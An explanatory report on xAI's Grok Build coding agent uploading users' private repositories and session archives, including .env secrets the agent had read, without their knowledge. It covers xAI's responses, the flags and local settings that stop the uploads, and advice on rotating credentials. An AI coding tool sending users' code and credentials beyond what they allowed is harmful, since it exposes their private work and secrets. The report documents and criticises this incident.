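The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. Its entry on the case, *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), is dated 13 July. The entry classifies the uploads as an incident (harm has happened) rather than a hazard (harm might happen), on the grounds that they violated users' privacy and intellectual property rights.

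The text looks authoritative, but it is AI-generated, and each passage is labeled as such. It attributes the uploads partly to a "malfunction", although Cereblab's recordings are entirely consistent with the program working as xAI had built it. It treats the violation of rights as settled, although the reports it summarized included no court ruling on the question. It also blames the AI system for the uploads, although ordinary code in Grok Build made them without being triggered by the model.

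The incident classification is still defensible because private code had left people's computers without their knowledge, and many users would count that as harm even if nobody at xAI ever opened the files. But citing the entry as an official finding would misuse it, since the OECD warns on the same page that the monitor's contents don't represent its views or those of its member countries.

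## What xAI changed, said and promised

On 13 July, soon after the findings began to spread, Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. Cereblab ran version 0.2.93 six more times that day and recorded no requests on the storage channel, according to The Hacker News. The settings that xAI's server sent to the program had changed too, and now included these values:

```
disable_codebase_upload: true
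trace_upload_enabled: false
```

In the third test, the second value had been `true`.

### A change on the server

Cereblab was still running version 0.2.93, so no update had changed the program. Only the server's reply had changed, so a server flag is by far the best explanation.

The absence of requests on the storage channel also rules out that xAI had started refusing uploads or that its storage already held every file. Refused uploads would have appeared in the log as attempts with error codes. Grok Build checks whether files are already stored by sending a `batch_exists` request on the same channel, so that would have appeared too.

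Peter Dedene's account received the same setting. Gergely reports that Wes Eklund, the Amazon engineer who had replied to Musk, was tracking the upload function and saw it stop when xAI changed a flag. Counting wetlink's check, four people saw the change, but that is a small sample, and a server can send different settings to different accounts. The Hacker News noted that xAI had not confirmed whether the change covered everyone or was permanent.

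A flag was a sensible first step because it takes effect without users installing anything. But it is easy to reverse, since version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code.

### The `/privacy` command, the server flags and the local settings

xAI's first public reply pointed individual users to a command, `/privacy`, which they type inside Grok Build. The command is easy to confuse with the flags that had stopped the uploads, and with the settings on the user's own computer.

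| Control | Who sets it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| `/privacy` | The user, inside Grok Build | Whether xAI keeps the user's coding data |
| Server flags | xAI | Whether Grok Build uploads, where no local setting overrides them |
| Local settings | The user, in environment variables or `~/.grok/config.toml` | Whether Grok Build uploads from that computer |

In a comment under Cereblab's analysis, the user Dhravya reported that `/privacy` changes a value called `codingDataRetentionOptOut`, but was unsure whether the command also changed the server flag. In its 14 July update, Cereblab reported testing the command while recording the traffic, and described it as a retention setting that doesn't block what Grok Build sends.

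The update doesn't describe the test. If Cereblab ran it after xAI had switched off the uploads, the recording could show that Grok Build still sent files over the model channel, but not whether `/privacy` would have stopped a repository upload. The label `/privacy` uses for its setting refers only to retention, which supports Cereblab's reading.

A user who wants to stop the upload on their own computer needs the local settings. Wetlink tested them and recommended these lines in the configuration file:

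```
[harness]
disable_codebase_upload = true

[features]
telemetry = false

[telemetry]
trace_upload = false
```

The first setting, which has the same name as one of the server flags, controls the repository copies. The other two control the session archives, which can contain the text of a `.env` file that the agent has read. A user who set only the first could still have sent xAI a password.

wetlink worked out that, for session archives, environment variables override the configuration file, which overrides the server's setting. If the file contains `trace_upload = false` and xAI's server sends `true`, the archives stay on the computer. But if the environment variable `GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD` is set to `true`, perhaps by a script the user has forgotten, Grok Build ignores the file's setting and uploads the archives.

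Leftover environment variables had spoiled wetlink's first test in this way. After wetlink removed them and corrected the result, the program's log contained `trace_upload_source=config`, which showed that the trace-upload setting now came from the file.

Wetlink calls the setting for repository copies a "hard veto" because Grok Build checks it at the end of the upload process, whatever the environment variables contain. To test this, wetlink put the veto in the configuration file and used an environment variable to force uploads on. The log recorded that the upload was skipped and nothing was added to the queue. This is good evidence that the setting worked, although it comes from the program's own log rather than a recording of its traffic.

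Wetlink listed some weak points in these protections. Variables set in a wrapper script have no effect when someone starts the program directly. Grok Build also updates itself by default, and an update could change what a setting does. Wetlink published a script to run after each update, which reports a failure if it doesn't detect the upload being blocked or if the block comes only from the server.

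### xAI's account of what it kept

xAI replied on X on 13 July and gave a longer account two days later, which Slashdot reproduces. According to the company, Grok Build had respected zero data retention since launch. Other users had always been able to turn off data upload, and xAI had honored that choice. In the early beta, the company had kept data by default from users without zero data retention. It ended that default on 12 July in response to feedback, and it was deleting the data it had kept.

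xAI admitted that it kept data by default, which the captures could not have shown. But nearly all of its account is about retention, and those statements could all be true even if Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, which is Cereblab's main finding.

According to Axios, xAI said that it never keeps traces or code from customers who have zero data retention. Cereblab tested only consumer logins, so its recordings neither support nor contradict the claim. Gergely took xAI's reply to mean that only these customers had escaped the uploads. xAI didn't go that far, and Grok Build could have uploaded their code without xAI retaining it.

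xAI also said that use through an API key respects zero data retention. This helps only customers who have the arrangement. The Register, in the passage on Slashdot, wrote that xAI applied it to enterprise customers by default, but a business should check. In the October FAQ, SpaceXSI describes it as something a team's administrator turns on, and advises most customers against it because it disables features that depend on stored data. Every API response carries a header, `x-zero-data-retention`, that indicates whether the arrangement is active. The header reports a setting, and a customer still has to trust the company to act on it.

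xAI's statement that users could always turn off data upload is harder to judge because xAI didn't name the control. If it meant the local settings, wetlink's tests indicate that Grok Build obeyed them. But wetlink mentions finding only the two telemetry settings in the program's guide, not `disable_codebase_upload`, the setting that stopped the repository uploads. If xAI meant `/privacy`, the statement conflicts with Cereblab's description of the command. Cereblab also says xAI added `/privacy` after the analysis appeared, in which case users had not always had it.

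Either way, few people would turn off an upload they didn't know about, and turning off "Improve the model", the setting they were most likely to find, didn't stop it.

If xAI had already turned off retention by default for everyone on 12 July, it is unclear why it was telling individual users on 13 July to run `/privacy` to turn retention off. The company may have been introducing the change gradually, or it may have mentioned the command mainly because it also offered to delete data already uploaded. xAI may also have been using "retention" loosely, to include the upload itself. In that case, its date for the change is close to 13 July, when wetlink and Cereblab found the uploads off.

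xAI ended by claiming that Grok Build now went "beyond other major coding products" in protecting privacy. The published comparisons don't support that. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle in Cereblab's test, so by turning its own upload off xAI matched them on this point. Whether it keeps less of what it receives than its competitors do is a separate question that neither comparison examined.

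### Musk's remarks and the promise to delete

Musk wrote in one post that keeping some data helped with debugging, that he would appreciate it if users allowed this, and that "your privacy settings are always respected". That post was the closest thing to an official explanation for the uploads. In another post, on 13 July, he promised that, as a precaution, all user data uploaded "before now" would be "completely and utterly deleted".

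The promise to delete is unusually broad. Taken literally, it covers repository copies, session archives and anything else users had uploaded, whether or not they had opted out. The company's statement of 15 July is narrower, referring to "coding data that was previously retained". It is also inconsistent about whether the deletion was finished. One sentence begins "With all retained data deleted", but a later one describes the deletion as still under way.

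Cereblab's update of 14 July describes the deletion as "not yet confirmed complete". A user can see that the program no longer uploads, but can't look inside the `grok-code-session-traces` bucket. Even an empty bucket wouldn't show that all the data was gone, because an engineer might have copied a project elsewhere to investigate a bug, and storage systems often keep backups. To show that, xAI would have to explain where copies could have gone and let someone independent inspect those places.

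On 15 July Musk made a similar offer for a different product, the social network X. He promised to publish all of its code and to invite outside reviewers to check that X was running the published code. Slashdot quotes this promise in its story about Grok Build, where a reader could easily think it was about the coding agent.

### What the published source code shows

xAI released Grok Build's source code on 15 July. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to the company's site, has the announcement appearing at 22:07 UTC. Gergely traces the decision to an exchange on X. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the uploads "concerning", a word Musk often uses about others, and Musk committed to publishing the code a few hours later. OpenAI's Codex was already open source.

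Musk had said the code would be published after a check for security vulnerabilities. xAI published it about a day later, and it showed signs of haste. Elliot Arledge, an engineer whom Gergely quotes, found that the project's automated tests wouldn't compile with Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, and produced more than 190 errors. After he repaired the setup, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. These failures suggest that xAI normally builds the program another way and hadn't tried the public version before releasing it, but they aren't evidence of a hidden upload.

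The session-upload function Willison found in the release returned a fixed error, `session_state_upload_unavailable`. This is a stronger safeguard than a flag that xAI can change from its server.

In October, The Stochastic Parrot searched a later copy of the public code, commit `2bdd1d6`, and found the same error. It found no match for `disable_codebase_upload` or `git bundle`. A program that reads a setting by name normally contains that name, so the absence of `disable_codebase_upload` suggests that xAI had removed the repository upload or left that part out of the release. Anyone still relying on wetlink's veto should therefore check whether their version reads it.

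The second result is weaker. Programmers often pass a command and its arguments as separate pieces of text, so a program could run `git bundle` without those two words ever appearing together:

```
Command::new("git").arg("bundle")
```

A search for `git bundle` would miss this line.

People who compile the published source themselves can read exactly what they run. Most people install the finished program instead, and they can be less sure that it matches the published code. According to the project's README, xAI copies the public code from its internal repository "periodically", and a file named `SOURCE_REV` records which internal version it came from. Outsiders can read that identifier but not the internal repository, and the public history lacks the commits behind at least two official builds.

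The release contained a single commit with no earlier history. Willison regretted this because it hid how the program had developed. The public code therefore can't show when xAI added the upload function, who approved it or what reason they gave in the commit message. Later changes will be visible if xAI keeps publishing them.

The 844,530 lines of Rust in this code don't show how xAI's servers behave. The program fetches its settings from a server that xAI controls and follows them. When the agent sends a file on the model channel, the server could discard it after replying or keep it for a year, and the code on the user's computer would be the same. The code also can't show whether xAI has deleted the repositories uploaded before 13 July.

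xAI also invited researchers to report security flaws, with rewards of $100 to $20,000. That gives outsiders a reason to examine the program, but not access to the storage.

### From late July to December 2026

The most concrete later change is a consent screen. Tech Dev Notes recorded that xAI added a description of it to the security FAQ on 28 July. On the screen, xAI asks Grok Build users to let it keep data to improve the product and model. They can change their answer later with `/privacy` or `/settings`. This answers the complaint that xAI hadn't asked for permission. The FAQ doesn't specify whether "code data" could include a whole repository, so users who agree may not know how much they are letting xAI keep.

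Grok Build was still uploading some kind of data, or had resumed doing so, by September. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), on the version of 4 September, lists changes to "turn-end trace uploads", which are uploads at the end of each turn of the conversation. A new setting, `harness.wait_for_uploads`, makes the program finish these uploads before it shows its response. The setting is off by default, but the change log gives no default for the uploads themselves.

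In scripted runs, where Grok Build runs a single prompt and exits, as in Cereblab's tests with `-p`, it now stays open to send what is still in the queue. It allows at least about 150 seconds for this.

In July, xAI used "trace" to mean the session archives, so these uploads may contain conversations and the text of files the agent has read. They may come only from people who accepted the consent screen. The change log does not mention repository copies, so it is not evidence that they had returned. Recording version 1.0.20 once with consent and once without would show what the uploads contained and whether refusing consent stopped them. It would not show how the terminal tool behaved in December, when it was running on Cursor's software.

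xAI does not appear to have announced that the deletion is complete, or to have published a fuller explanation of why it collected repositories. In July, CyberInsider pointed out that the company had issued no advisory on whether the stored data included Git history or credentials, and had not said whether it would notify the people affected. Those questions seem to be still open.

No lawsuit over the repository uploads has come to light, and it is unclear whether any regulator has opened an inquiry. A separate proposed class action in California, *Skaggs v. X.AI LLC*, accuses xAI of sharing users' chatbot conversations with Google, Meta and TikTok through tracking code on Grok.com, according to ClassAction.org's *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*. The plaintiff filed it on 14 May, the day Grok Build launched and two months before Cereblab's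 analysis. In that case, Google allegedly received data for advertising, whereas for Grok Build it supplied the storage.

*Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in November the security firm Claroc found 35,578 apps open without a login. That flaw is in the chat product's Build mode and is separate from the repository uploads.

### Which credentials to replace

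xAI has not said which versions uploaded repositories. It did describe keeping data by default as its practice in the early beta, which began on 14 May. Anyone who used Grok Build between then and 13 July without zero data retention should therefore assume that their projects may be among the uploads, unless they had turned uploading off locally.

For these users, the advice from The Hacker News applies: replace any credential in a tracked file, in the Git history, or in a file the agent read, which can include an ignored `.env` file. The history needs a search of its own. This command looks through every branch for some common names:

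```
$ git log --all -p | grep -E 'API_KEY|PASSWORD|SECRET|TOKEN'
```

It will miss a key stored under an unusual name, so an empty result doesn't prove that the history is clean. People who started Grok Build in their home directory should also replace their SSH keys as a precaution, since an old key may give access to every server its owner works on. Making a new key takes a few minutes.

To replace a credential, its owner creates a new one with the service that issued the original, puts it where the program needs it, and then cancels the old one. Canceling matters most because the service will accept the old key from anyone who has a copy until the owner cancels it, even if the owner has edited the `.env` file.

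Developers still need to replace any keys in the uploaded repositories even if xAI deletes the data as promised, because someone may already have read them. xAI has not said whether anyone opened the repositories while it had them. Developers also can't check xAI's storage, but they can confirm that a key has been canceled by trying to log in with it.
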